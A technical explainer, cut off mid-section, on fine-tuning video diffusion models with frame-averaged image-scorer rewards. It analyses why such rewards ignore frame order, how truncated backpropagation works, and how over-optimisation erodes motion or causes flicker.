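# Using image scorers frame by frame to fine-tune video diffusion models, and how the score gets exploited

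## Image scorers and the reward fine-tuning of video models

A video diffusion model is a neural network that generates short clips, usually from a written prompt, by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers train these models on very large collections of web video, and the clips tend to resemble that source. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) lists dull colours, poor camera angles and a loose fit between clip and prompt as common complaints. Reward fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that aims to correct such faults. A separate network, the reward model, scores each clip the video model generates, and training adjusts the video model's weights to raise the score. The video model before this second round is called the base model.

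Reward fine-tuning of video models has often used an image scorer as the reward model. An image scorer takes one image, with or without its prompt, and outputs a number for quality or human preference. The usual recipe scores individual frames and averages the results to get the reward. This average does not depend on the order of the frames, and tuning on it can produce oversaturated colour, a uniform style, flicker (rapid unwanted change of brightness, colour or texture between neighbouring frames) or a nearly motionless video.

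### Latent video diffusion

During training, a forward process mixes a clean clip $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ counts noise levels up to a maximum $T$, commonly 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes $x_t$, the level $t$ and the prompt $c$, and estimates the noise. The training loss is the squared distance between that estimate and the noise that was added.

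To generate a clip, a sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats at the next lower noise level until the clip is clean. Samplers such as DDIM skip most of the thousand levels. *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt at reward fine-tuning for video, used 20 steps. The first steps determine the clip's coarse layout and the later ones fill in detail, which matters a lot for methods that train only the last step or two.

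Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of compute. ModelScopeT2V, the open text-to-video model that Yuan and colleagues tuned, outputs 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or about a million pixels per clip. An encoder therefore compresses each clip into a smaller array, the latent, and the noising and denoising happen there. ModelScopeT2V's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight each, so the denoising network processes 64 times fewer positions per frame. A decoder then turns the denoised latent back into frames. Image scorers take pixels as input, so every reward computation has to pass through the decoder, as does every gradient from the reward to the weights.

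A network that denoised each frame of a sixteen-frame video separately would produce sixteen unrelated pictures. In the older design, spatial layers combine information within each frame and temporal attention layers combine features across frames, so the noise estimate for frame 7 depends on all sixteen frames. Steady objects and continuous motion depend on these connections between frames. Reward fine-tuning can alter the weights of the temporal layers along with all the others, which is one way a score computed on single frames can damage motion.

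Newer systems such as Wan and HunyuanVideo separate space and time less sharply. According to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training after the initial large-scale run, these models use a transformer whose tokens cover space and time together. The encoder also compresses along the time axis, so one slice of the latent represents several video frames. Li and colleagues add that this compression makes fine temporal detail harder to access in later training.

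Reward fine-tuning seldom touches all of these weights. Most of the work on video uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. For a layer with weight matrix $W_0$ and input $x$, the adapted output is

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, and only they change. If $W_0$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the add-on has rank 8, training updates 16,000 numbers in place of a million. The saving in memory is the obvious attraction. Yuan and colleagues also wanted protection against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model already had. And because everything new sits in $BA$, one can multiply that term by a factor between 0 and 1 after training and so slide between the base model and the tuned one, as Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*,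 did with image models.

### Three image scorers

Much of the work on video uses three scorers: the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore. All three are built on CLIP, a model that gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of image scorers, groups them together for this reason and separates them from ImageReward, another common scorer, which uses a different architecture called BLIP. Prabhudesai and colleagues combined the aesthetic predictor with HPSv2.1, a successor of HPSv2, in some of their runs. Because the two share a type of backbone, they may provide a less independent check on each other than they appear to.

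The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using a prompt. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, released it in 2022 to pick attractive images out of a web scrape of several billion. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the target as people's answers when asked how much they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The widely used second version is a linear model, in effect a weighted sum of the coordinates of the image's CLIP vector. Schuhmann also trained more complicated versions, some with slightly lower error, but kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to him.

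Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, but that number covers only one of its three sources. Schuhmann lists 176,000 rated AI-generated pictures, about 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest, and 15,000 logos. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, counted 146,372, 255,530 and 26,730 images in these datasets, respectively. They also found that 18 volunteers scored the logos and that the 50 most active contributors supplied 87.4% of the ratings on the generated pictures.

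This base is narrow, and the predictor consistently scores some styles higher than others. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 works from the WikiArt encyclopedia, and realistic landscapes, city views and portraits scored highest throughout. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of French cityscapes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Tuning a video model on this predictor pushes its output toward the high-scoring styles, whatever the prompt asks for.

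HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) takes the image and the prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, started from a large CLIP model and fine-tuned it on comparisons. The score of image $x$ for prompt $p$ is the similarity of their two vectors,

$$s(p,x) = \frac{\mathrm{Enc}_{\mathrm{txt}}(p)\cdot \mathrm{Enc}_{\mathrm{img}}(x)}{\tau}$$

with $\tau$ a learned scaling constant. For two images with the same prompt, the model turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first, $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, and training pushes that probability toward the choice the annotator made. The data came from 57 paid contractors without special training in art, who ranked outputs of several image generators, with some real photographs mixed in. The total is 798,090 pairwise choices. The abstract puts these on 433,760 *pairs* of images, but the detailed counts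 (107,515 training groups of four images, plus 3,700 test images) add up to exactly 433,760 *images*, so the abstract's wording looks like a slip.

PickScore has the same inputs, the same kind of architecture and nearly the same loss, but it was trained on choices made by people who had written the prompts themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these choices for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application that showed users two images for each prompt and let them pick one or declare a tie. The training set holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore often chooses a prettier image than plain CLIP does, and that this image is sometimes less faithful to the prompt. Including the prompt as an input therefore does not guarantee that it determines the score.

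How well these scorers predict human preferences depends heavily on how different the two images are. On HPSv2's own test set, which compares images from nine generators of very uneven quality, Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.3% for HPSv2, 79.8% for PickScore and 76.8% for the aesthetic predictor. On a test set of images from Stable Diffusion alone (a widely used open image generator), the figures dropped to 65.7%, 62.9% and 57.4%, and two human annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore reached 70.5% and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%, which equals random guessing under that test's scoring of ties. Fine-tuning compares a model's outputs with slightly altered outputs of the same model, which is presumably closer to the harder tests, where the scorers are weakest.

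Later versions do better on the benchmarks. *HPSv3* (2025) reports 85.4% on the HPSv2 test set and 76.9% on a new, harder one, where it reports a margin of 19.3% over HPSv2 and 17.2% over PickScore. Most of the video experiments predate HPSv3. The human ratings and choices behind the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all concern still images.

### The objective and how it fails

Reward fine-tuning looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward over prompts and samples:

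$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

The trainer draws a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, runs the sampler, and scores the output with a reward $r$. For video, the output is a clip, and in the cases of interest $r$ is an average of image scores over its frames. Black and colleagues maximise the reward with reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward's value. Clark and colleagues use its gradient, which they can compute because the scorers are differentiable neural networks.

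This formula includes neither the original training videos nor the base model. The fine-tuned model keeps what the base model learned about motion, variety and plausible lighting only because training starts from the base model's weights and stops after changing them a little. With unlimited optimisation, the model would produce only the highest-scoring videos. If the scorer doesn't take the prompt as input, as with the aesthetic predictor, those videos would be the same for every prompt.

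Clark and colleagues saw something similar with still images when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The pictures improved at first, but with further training the model collapsed to very similar high-scoring images. The predictor scores each image separately, so the reward did not penalize producing nearly the same picture repeatedly.

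This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the reward was meant to measure. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward still rises while quality falls. In the animal example, it starts somewhere between the improved pictures and the identical ones. The reward curve alone will not show where, because it rises both before and after that point. Clark and colleagues are fairly relaxed about the episode. They see reward hacking as exposing a deficiency in the reward, and a fast tuning method as useful partly because it finds the deficiency quickly. That view is reasonable for someone developing rewards, but less reassuring for someone who has to ship the tuned model.

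### Why image scorers, for video

Researchers used image scorers to fine-tune video models because they had few alternatives. In December 2023, Yuan and colleagues wrote that they had chosen HPSv2 because there was no dedicated reward model for human preferences in video. They said that collecting such preferences on a large scale was too expensive, and that running a scorer of HPSv2's size on every frame of a clip also took a lot of computation. They assumed that preferences about images would carry over to videos, which they called "natural extensions of images", but acknowledged that a good video also needs fluid motion between frames. The following year, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried some video-level rewards, which come from models that take several frames together and can therefore respond to their order. One of these models classified actions, and another measured how well the frames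 of a clip predict one another. Neither task is the same as predicting which of two clips a person would prefer.

Some human judgements of generated video did exist by then. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, had people compare pairs of generated clips, though mainly to validate a benchmark. VBench rates a video model on 16 dimensions, each with around 100 prompts of its own, and much of the evidence on reward-tuned video models is reported as VBench scores. The six dimensions below recur most. Higher is better in every row except dynamic degree, which measures how often there is movement, not how good the movement is. Huang and colleagues added it because a completely static clip can do well on the other temporal dimensions. Aesthetic quality is again scored by the LAION predictor, so a model tuned on that predictor is being evaluated with its own reward.

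| Dimension | How VBench computes it |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | The LAION aesthetic predictor scores each frame; VBench rescales the scores to 0–1 and averages over frames |
| Imaging quality | MUSIQ, a network for detecting distortions such as blur, noise and over-exposure, scores each frame; VBench divides by 100 and averages over frames |
| Temporal flickering | Mean absolute pixel difference between consecutive frames, on static clips only, converted so that 1 means no difference |
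| Motion smoothness | VBench drops every second frame, reconstructs it with a frame-interpolation model, and converts the mean absolute error against the real frame so that 1 means no error |
| Dynamic degree | The share of clips that are not static, where the average of the largest 5% of motion estimates (optical flow from the RAFT model) decides whether a clip counts as static |
| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame's DINO image features to those of the first frame and of the preceding frame, averaged over the clip |

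## Turning an image scorer into a video reward

Written out for a clip of $N$ decoded frames $f_k$ and a prompt $c$, with $r$ as the image scorer, the average over frames is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(f_k, c)$$

The per-frame reward $R$ is the average of the image scorer's scores across a clip's frames. For a four-frame clip with scores of 5.2, 5.6, 5.4 and 5.0, $R$ is 21.2/4 = 5.3.

This crude kind of reward agrees with people fairly often when clips are very short. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often various scorers picked the same clip out of a pair as human judges did, leaving out ties, so guessing gives 50%. On a public test set of clips up to two seconds long, PickScore reached 75.4% and HPSv2 73.0%. On Xu and colleagues' own six-second clips, the figures were 61.6% and 62.5%. They attribute the drop to the dynamic information in longer videos,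 which single-frame scorers neglect. That is probably only part of the explanation, because VideoScore, which takes the whole video as input, fell even further, from 71.4% to 54.9%. The two test sets also come from different teams, so clip length is not the only difference between them.

Scoring every frame also helps catch brief distortions. *Thinking with Frames* (2026) points out that distorted shapes show up within individual frames, and that existing video reward models sample only about two frames per second. Those models can miss a hand that is deformed for only a few frames. A per-frame reward includes those frames, but averaging dilutes the fault. If one frame out of sixteen drops from 5.3 to 3.7, $R$ falls by only 0.1.

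### Sums, means and weights

Prabhudesai and colleagues describe their reward as the mean over frames but write it as a sum. The two differ by a factor of $N$, so they rank clips of a fixed length identically. The factor matters once the trainer adds a second loss. If the frames' gradients are similar in size and direction, moving from 16 frames to 80 makes the gradient of a sum about five times larger, while the other loss stays the same. Using the mean avoids this. *Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an image reward with a distillation loss, which trains one model to imitate another, and normalises its losses to the same scale.

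The frames need not count equally. A general version is

$$R_w = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\, r(f_k, c), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Yuan and colleagues weight the central frames most heavily. The extreme case is to score only one frame. The model card for *CogVideoX-Fun-V1.5-Reward-LoRAs*, a set of reward-tuned add-ons from Alibaba's AI platform group (PAI), discusses scoring only the first frame, while Zhang and colleagues score only the last. Both teams were trying to keep motion in the video.

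### Scoring a few random frames

Training on all sixteen frames of a clip means decoding all sixteen and holding the intermediate results of the decoder and the scorer in memory until the gradient has passed back through them. Prabhudesai and colleagues save memory by decoding and scoring only a random subset. On average this changes nothing about the reward. If the trainer draws the frame number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $N$, then

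$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[r(f_k,c)\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,r(f_k,c) = R$$

Differentiation is linear, so the gradient from one random frame equals, on average, the gradient of the full $R$. The same is true for a random subset of any size, and for the method Yuan and colleagues use, which samples one random frame from each of several equal segments.

Scoring only randomly chosen frames makes the reward noisy. In the four-frame example, a single random frame yields 5.2, 5.6, 5.4 or 5.0 with equal probability, so the reward has a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Averaging two different random frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.13. Sampling frames also saves computation only in the decoder and the scorer. The denoising network still has to process the whole clip, because its estimate for any frame depends on the others. Where the decoder expands one slice of the latent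 into several frames, decoding one frame will probably require decoding its neighbours too.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless say that sparse sampling, besides reducing computation, lessens the damage to the continuity of motion that they saw in early runs with dense scoring. The expected objective is the same for both, so any difference has to come from the course of training. One possible cause is the optimiser. Adam-type optimisers, which are common, divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, including its noise, so a noisier gradient makes slower progress. The sparse run may therefore have moved less far from the base model after the same number of steps. This is a guess, and the published comparison can't confirm or refute it because it shows frames from only one example, a dog walking in a park.

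### Frame order has no effect

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering $\pi$ of the frames,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(f_{\pi(k)},c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(f_k,c)$$

The example clip's four frames have 24 possible orders, and the clip scores 5.3 in all of them, including when it plays backwards and in the 22 orders where the action jumps around.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tests whether frame order matters to video-understanding models by comparing a model's accuracy on a normal video with its accuracy on the same frames shuffled and on one frame repeated. Shuffling the frames never changes a per-frame reward. Repeating frame $k$ throughout the clip gives a reward of $r(f_k,c)$, and the average of that over all $k$ is $R$, so holding one randomly chosen frame still earns, on average, the same reward as the original clip.

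Flicker depends entirely on which frames are next to each other, so a reward that averages per-frame scores can fail to penalise it. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026), a paper on video compression, describes metrics averaged over frames as "by construction blind" to flicker. A flickering clip loses reward only if the flicker also makes individual frames look worse.

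Unequal weights make the reward depend on where the good frames are, but this doesn't help much because the reward still includes no comparison between one frame and the next. With weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, the example clip scores 5.37, and moving its two best frames to the ends lowers the score to 5.23.

### Each frame has its own gradient

Reward backpropagation trains the model with the gradient of the reward. For the pixels of frame $k$, that gradient is

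$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial f_k} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial r(f_k,c)}{\partial f_k}$$

The gradient of a per-frame reward with respect to one frame depends only on that frame, so the gradient for frame 7 is the same whether frame 6 is nearly identical to it or shows a different scene. By contrast, a term such as $-\lambda\lVert f_k - f_{k-1}\rVert^2$ penalises differences between neighbours. Its gradient for frame $k$ is $-2\lambda(f_k - f_{k-1})$, which pulls the frame toward the preceding one, more strongly the further apart they are. A per-frame reward has no such pull. If the scorer's gradient favours warmer light in frame 6 and cooler light in frame 7, the reward pushes the two frames in opposite directions.

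In practice the model doesn't adjust each frame separately. The gradient passes on to the weights $\theta$, which all frames share:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r(f_k,c)}{\partial f_k}$$

Contributions to this sum add up when they agree across frames and partly cancel when they disagree, so a change that helps every frame, such as richer colour or sharper fur, tends to come through strongly and appear in all frames together. The temporal layers also link the frames, as does a decoder that builds several frames from one slice of the latent.

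These links are the only source of agreement between frames, and the reward does not directly encourage preserving them. If weakening a temporal layer lets each frame score slightly higher, the gradient favours weakening it. Yuan and colleagues observed that when a model's handling of time degrades, the individual frames often degrade too, because the spatial and temporal weights are intertwined. This may offer some indirect protection, since the gradient would oppose changes that lower the frame scores, but mild flicker that leaves every frame attractive would not be penalised.

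### A still clip is always among the optima

Let $r^*$ be the highest score that $r$ gives to any image for the prompt $c$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so $R \le r^*$, with equality only when every frame scores $r^*$. A clip that repeats the best image throughout meets this condition, as does a sequence of unrelated images that each score $r^*$. A smoothly moving clip would also meet it if every frame scored $r^*$.

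No real model reaches $r^*$, but a similar argument applies to ordinary clips. Replacing every frame of a clip with a copy of its highest-scoring frame raises the reward from the average frame score to the highest, unless all the frames already had the same score. In the example, freezing the clip on its second frame raises $R$ from 5.3 to 5.6.

Now suppose that this second frame exists in a warm palette and a cool palette, and that both versions score 5.6. A clip that alternates between them has the same reward as the frozen one:

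| Clip | Frame scores | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, continuous motion | 5.2, 5.6, 5.4, 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Shuffled, motion jumps | 5.4, 5.0, 5.2, 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Second frame repeated, no motion | 5.6, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Warm and cool palettes alternating, strong flicker | 5.6, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Continuous motion with no weak frame | 5.6, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 5.6 |

The last row shows that the formula doesn't penalise motion itself. Motion lowers the reward when it takes the clip through lower-scoring frames, which it usually does. A walking animal passes through awkward poses, a turning head hides the face, and fast movement causes blur. Yuan and colleagues show a clip from their base model in which a dog's sudden movement blurs one frame. The model can raise the score of such a frame by drawing the moving dog more sharply or by having the dog move less.

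Scoring each frame against the prompt adds to the problem. Suppose the prompt is "a girl opens a box and a kitten climbs out". A faithful clip starts with a closed box and no kitten, but the scorer compares that opening frame with the whole sentence. The frame that fits the sentence best probably shows the box open and the kitten halfway out, so a clip that stays at that moment outscores one that shows the event happening. Prabhudesai and colleagues make the related point that rewards computed on the whole video would let some frames depart from the prompt and would allow more movement.

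If the reward depends only on one fixed frame, such as the last, replacing the other frames with copies of it doesn't change the reward. A still clip remains an optimum, but the model no longer gains anything by freezing.

### Stillness or flicker

The claims so far about order, gradients and optima follow from the formula alone. Only experiments can show which of these optima training moves toward, and the evidence is stronger for lost motion than for flicker.

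Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Starting from the smallest version of Wan2.1, they built a fast video generator that produces a clip in successive chunks. They then tuned it with ImageReward, scoring the last frame in one run and randomly selected frames in another. Scoring random frames lowered the motion degree by more than 10 percentage points. It has the same expected objective as scoring all frames, so the test in effect compares the ordinary per-frame reward with a last-frame reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that ImageReward does not account for time, but this was true in both runs. The runs differed in how many frames the reward acted on, which fits the argument that freezing the video raises the reward only when several frames count. The result comes from one scorer and one small model, and they give the drop only as a rounded figure.

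Alibaba PAI tuned its CogVideoX-Fun model with HPSv2.1 and with MPS, another image scorer trained on human preferences, and found that the videos became less dynamic. Scoring only the first frame reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The remaining loss of motion presumably came through the weights shared across frames, since a change that makes the first frame look more like a posed photograph can also affect later frames. The model card gives no measurements of motion.

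The main evidence of flicker comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found by eye that tuning on a plain mean of HPSv2 scores produced twitching structures and jittering colours. Prabhudesai and colleagues warned that a per-frame reward could make all frames identical or incoherent, but reported that neither happened. The two teams used different base models, scorers and training lengths, so their results don't isolate a cause. The formula suggests a few factors that could decide the outcome.

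Whether frame-by-frame training makes a clip flicker or reduces its motion depends partly on how smoothly the scorer responds to small changes in an image. Suppose training moved the pixels directly, shifting each frame at every step by $\eta/N$ times the scorer's gradient for that frame. If that gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance between two images, the gap between neighbouring frames grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\beta/N$ per step. When that factor is 1.01, the gap can grow at most 2.7-fold in 100 steps, so similar frames stay fairly similar. When it is 1.1, the limit is above 10,000-fold, which is too loose to guarantee any similarity. With a rough scorer, a slightly warm frame can move toward a warm palette while its slightly cooler neighbour moves toward a cool one. Both gain reward, and the clip begins to flicker. A smooth scorer moves the two frames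 in similar directions, and the remaining way to gain reward is to bring the weaker frames closer to the stronger ones, which reduces change over the clip. This argument assumes that pixels are trained directly, and a real model's shared weights would dampen the divergence. Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much their scorers' outputs vary between neighbouring frames.

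Another factor is how firmly training holds the model to what it learned before. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit pre-training for the absence of collapse in their runs. The best numbers come from *CoRe* (2026), although its reward model scores video latents and is not an image scorer. Without an anchor to the earlier training, the generated videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Keeping an ordinary generative training loss alongside the reward as an anchor prevented the collapse. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but the videos still lost most of their motion, with dynamic degree falling from 68.06 to 27.78. A model can therefore lose motion even when the reward is not computed frame by frame. Li and colleagues add that a coarse reward can instead encourage exaggerated motion.

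The choice of denoising steps to train probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues found that their generator had learned consistent motion before it had much texture, which matches the general pattern of coarse structure first and detail later. Yuan and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues pass the gradient through only the last step, where it acts mostly on texture and colour. This should cause colour jitter more than frozen motion, and Yuan and colleagues do report colour jitter. Training only the last step can still affect motion, because the earlier steps use the same weights. Zhang and colleagues' generator has only four steps, so each does more of the denoising, and its motion did decrease. None of these teams reports both motion and flicker for different choices of trained steps.

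## Backpropagating the image score through the sampler

A differentiable scorer gives a direct route from a clip's score back to the weights of the model that made it. The route runs from the score to the pixels of each frame, through the decoder to the latent, and then back through every denoising step. It is long and expensive, and Clark and colleagues found with image models that training works better without most of it. The work on video took over their shortcut. One training step looks like this:

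1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise.
2. Run the sampler without recording gradients until only $K$ denoising steps remain.
3. Run the last $K$ steps with recording switched on.
4. Choose some frames and decode them from the latent into pixels.
5. Score each decoded frame and average the scores.
6. Send the gradient of the average back through the scorer, the decoder and the $K$ recorded steps, and change the weights so that the reward rises.

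This is usually called truncated backpropagation. Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both print the update as $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward. Implemented as printed, this update lowers the score. The minus sign is correct in Yuan et al., who define the loss as the negative of the reward.

### What truncation saves and what it drops

Number the sampler's $D$ steps backwards, so that step 1 is the last one. Let $z_i$ be the latent that enters step $i$, and $z_0$ the finished latent. The full gradient then has one term per step:

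$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial z_{i-1}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_{i-1},\qquad \lambda_{i-1}=\frac{dR}{dz_{i-1}}$$

The factor in brackets is the effect of the weights on the output of step $i$ alone. The vector $\lambda_{i-1}$ is the effect of that output on the reward through all the later steps. Truncation keeps the terms with $i \le K$ and sets the rest to zero. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which fits many reward-tuning methods into one framework, describes this as giving up consistency to save memory. Unlike the full sum, the truncated sum is a biased estimate of the true gradient.

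For an image model, storing the intermediate results of a complete sampling run can take several terabytes of GPU memory, according to *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), an earlier paper by Prabhudesai and three co-authors. Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this by storing only the latent that enters each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. But the backward pass still goes through the network once for every step, compared with once in total when $K=1$.

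Clark and colleagues expected truncation to save computation and were surprised that it also made each training step more effective. They tuned Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 with 50 sampling steps and $K$ set to 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50, and smaller values trained faster and reached higher final scores. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, results got worse as $K$ grew beyond 10. The likely cause is the size of the gradient, which exploded as $K$ increased. Each extra step multiplies $\lambda$ by another matrix, and if every multiplication lengthens it by 10%, fifty of them lengthen it more than a hundredfold. Clipping the gradient helped, but large values of $K$ still did worse than small ones.

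Truncation may also slow reward hacking. In their earlier paper, Prabhudesai's team reported that backpropagating through the whole chain quickly over-optimised the model until it collapsed, so for each update they chose at random how far back the gradient should go. They later gave preventing over-optimisation as one reason for truncating backpropagation with video models.

Work on image models produced two refinements of the last-step method. ReFL, the procedure that accompanied ImageReward, stops sampling at a random late step, estimates the clean image in one jump, and scores the estimate, so it trains more than the last step. Clark and colleagues proposed a variant that adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again, and sums the reward gradients over several such copies. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as plain $K=1$ for roughly 10% more computation.

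With video, the memory needed to backpropagate through the decoder also becomes a constraint. When Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to tune the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with a pixel-space reward in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, decoding all 81 frames with gradients ran out of memory. Decoding only the first frame took 55 GB. On a model of that size, the choice of which frames to reward therefore depends partly on the available memory.

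### Texture settles late, motion early

What truncation drops depends on what the earlier steps do. For $K=1$ and a DDIM sampler, the last step computes

$$z_0=\frac{z_1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_1,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}$$

and the truncated gradient is

$$g=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\bar\alpha}}\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_1,c)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_0}$$

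with $\bar\alpha$ taken at the noise level of that step. Yuan and colleagues use a 20-step schedule whose last step works at level 1 of 1,000, where almost no noise remains. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.999 there, the square root is about 0.03, so changing the noise estimate changes the finished latent by only about 3% as much. The last step can touch up a surface, but it can't move a dog's legs.

Several studies of video models find that motion is determined much earlier. *VideoJAM* (2025) demonstrated this on a few existing videos by adding noise to return them to step 20, 60 or 80 of the generation and letting the model finish. From step 20 the whole video changed. From step 60 its coarse motion and structure survived, and from step 80 the appearance seemed settled too. *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) reached a similar conclusion at larger scale by changing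 only the prompt's words about appearance during chosen ranges of steps. Changes during early steps strongly affected the motion, while later changes mainly altered spatial detail.

*Beyond the Golden Data* (2026) damaged some video clips with blur, compression or noise and shuffled the frames of others, then compared the training gradient from each altered clip with the gradient from the original. Poor picture quality made little difference to the gradient at high diffusion noise levels, and shuffling made little difference at low ones. The experiment used the ordinary denoising loss, not a reward, but it implies that a reward gradient that enters only at the last sampling step, where noise is low, probably carries little information about motion, even when the reward scores several frames together.

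Backpropagating through only the last sampling step can still alter motion, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested for this effect on images by applying the trained LoRA during only part of sampling, and found that the early steps also contributed to the tuned look. The truncated gradient treats $z_1$ as fixed, so it omits the update's effect on the steps that produced $z_1$. In a video model those steps determine the motion, so any damage to it would be a side effect that the gradient does not correct.

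Mi and colleagues trained different parts of the sampling run separately, but with a different kind of reward. Their reward model scores motion quality directly from noisy latents, without decoding them. They alternated reward updates with ordinary training on real videos. Their own test set had 100 prompts drawn from portrait videos. Human anatomy is a measure from VBench2, a follow-up to VBench.

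| Steps trained | Dynamic degree, own prompts | Dynamic degree, VBench | Human anatomy, own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.00 | 68.06 | 84.24 |
| First third, most noise | 51.00 | 48.61 | 87.52 |
| Middle third | 51.00 | 76.39 | 89.38 |
| Last third, least noise | 44.00 | 58.33 | 91.54 |
| All steps | 68.00 | 76.39 | 94.73 |

On the team's own prompts, training the late steps helped anatomy most and movement least, roughly as expected. On VBench, however, training the first third of the steps reduced movement more than training the last third did. Training the early steps evidently isn't enough to protect motion, even with a reward meant to measure it.

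### InstructVideo

Yuan and colleagues published InstructVideo, the first of the two main experiments on video, in December 2023. They tuned ModelScopeT2V on HPSv2 with $K=1$ and a rank-4 LoRA, which had 1.58 million trainable parameters compared with the model's 1,347 million. Training ran for 20,000 steps on four A100 GPUs with eight clips per batch. The prompts described the same 45 animal species that Black and colleagues had used for images.

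Unusually, each training step starts from a real clip. For each species, the team took about 20 captioned clips, without filtering them for quality, from WebVid10M, the web-video collection on which ModelScopeT2V had trained. A training step adds noise to one of these clips up to a level $\tau = 0.6$ and lets the model denoise the result. With 20 sampling steps, the model starts at noise level 551 of 1,000 and runs the last 12 steps, which skips the first 40% of the denoising. Only the last sampling step carries a gradient. Yuan and colleagues describe the procedure as editing because they think reward tuning should adjust a model's output only slightly.

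At this noise level, some of a training clip's layout and movement should come from real footage. When a user gives the tuned model a prompt, it starts from pure noise instead and applies its altered weights in eight noisier steps that were skipped in training, which is when motion forms.

Yuan and colleagues chose $\tau$ = 0.6 after a sweep. Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the best HPSv2 score the model could reach, and at low levels prolonged training ended in a sharp decline. They attribute this to how little the model can change a clip that is barely noisy. With $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the reward rose only slowly per hour of training. Even at 0.6, training beyond 20,000 steps could raise the score further while the picture got worse, so they stopped there. Sampling with 50 steps during tuning also worked, but more slowly.

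### Rewarding the central frames

The team first tried to fix the damage that dense scoring did to motion with segment sampling, which scores one random frame from each of four segments. With an equal-weight mean of the four scores, objects still twitched and colours jittered. The team attributes this to the plain mean, which pushes all frame scores to be equally high even though they naturally vary over a clip.

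The second remedy gives each sampled frame $g$ a weight that shrinks with its distance from the middle of the clip:

$$f=e^{-\lambda\,|g-F/2|},\qquad R=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} f_i\, r(x^{g(i)},c)$$

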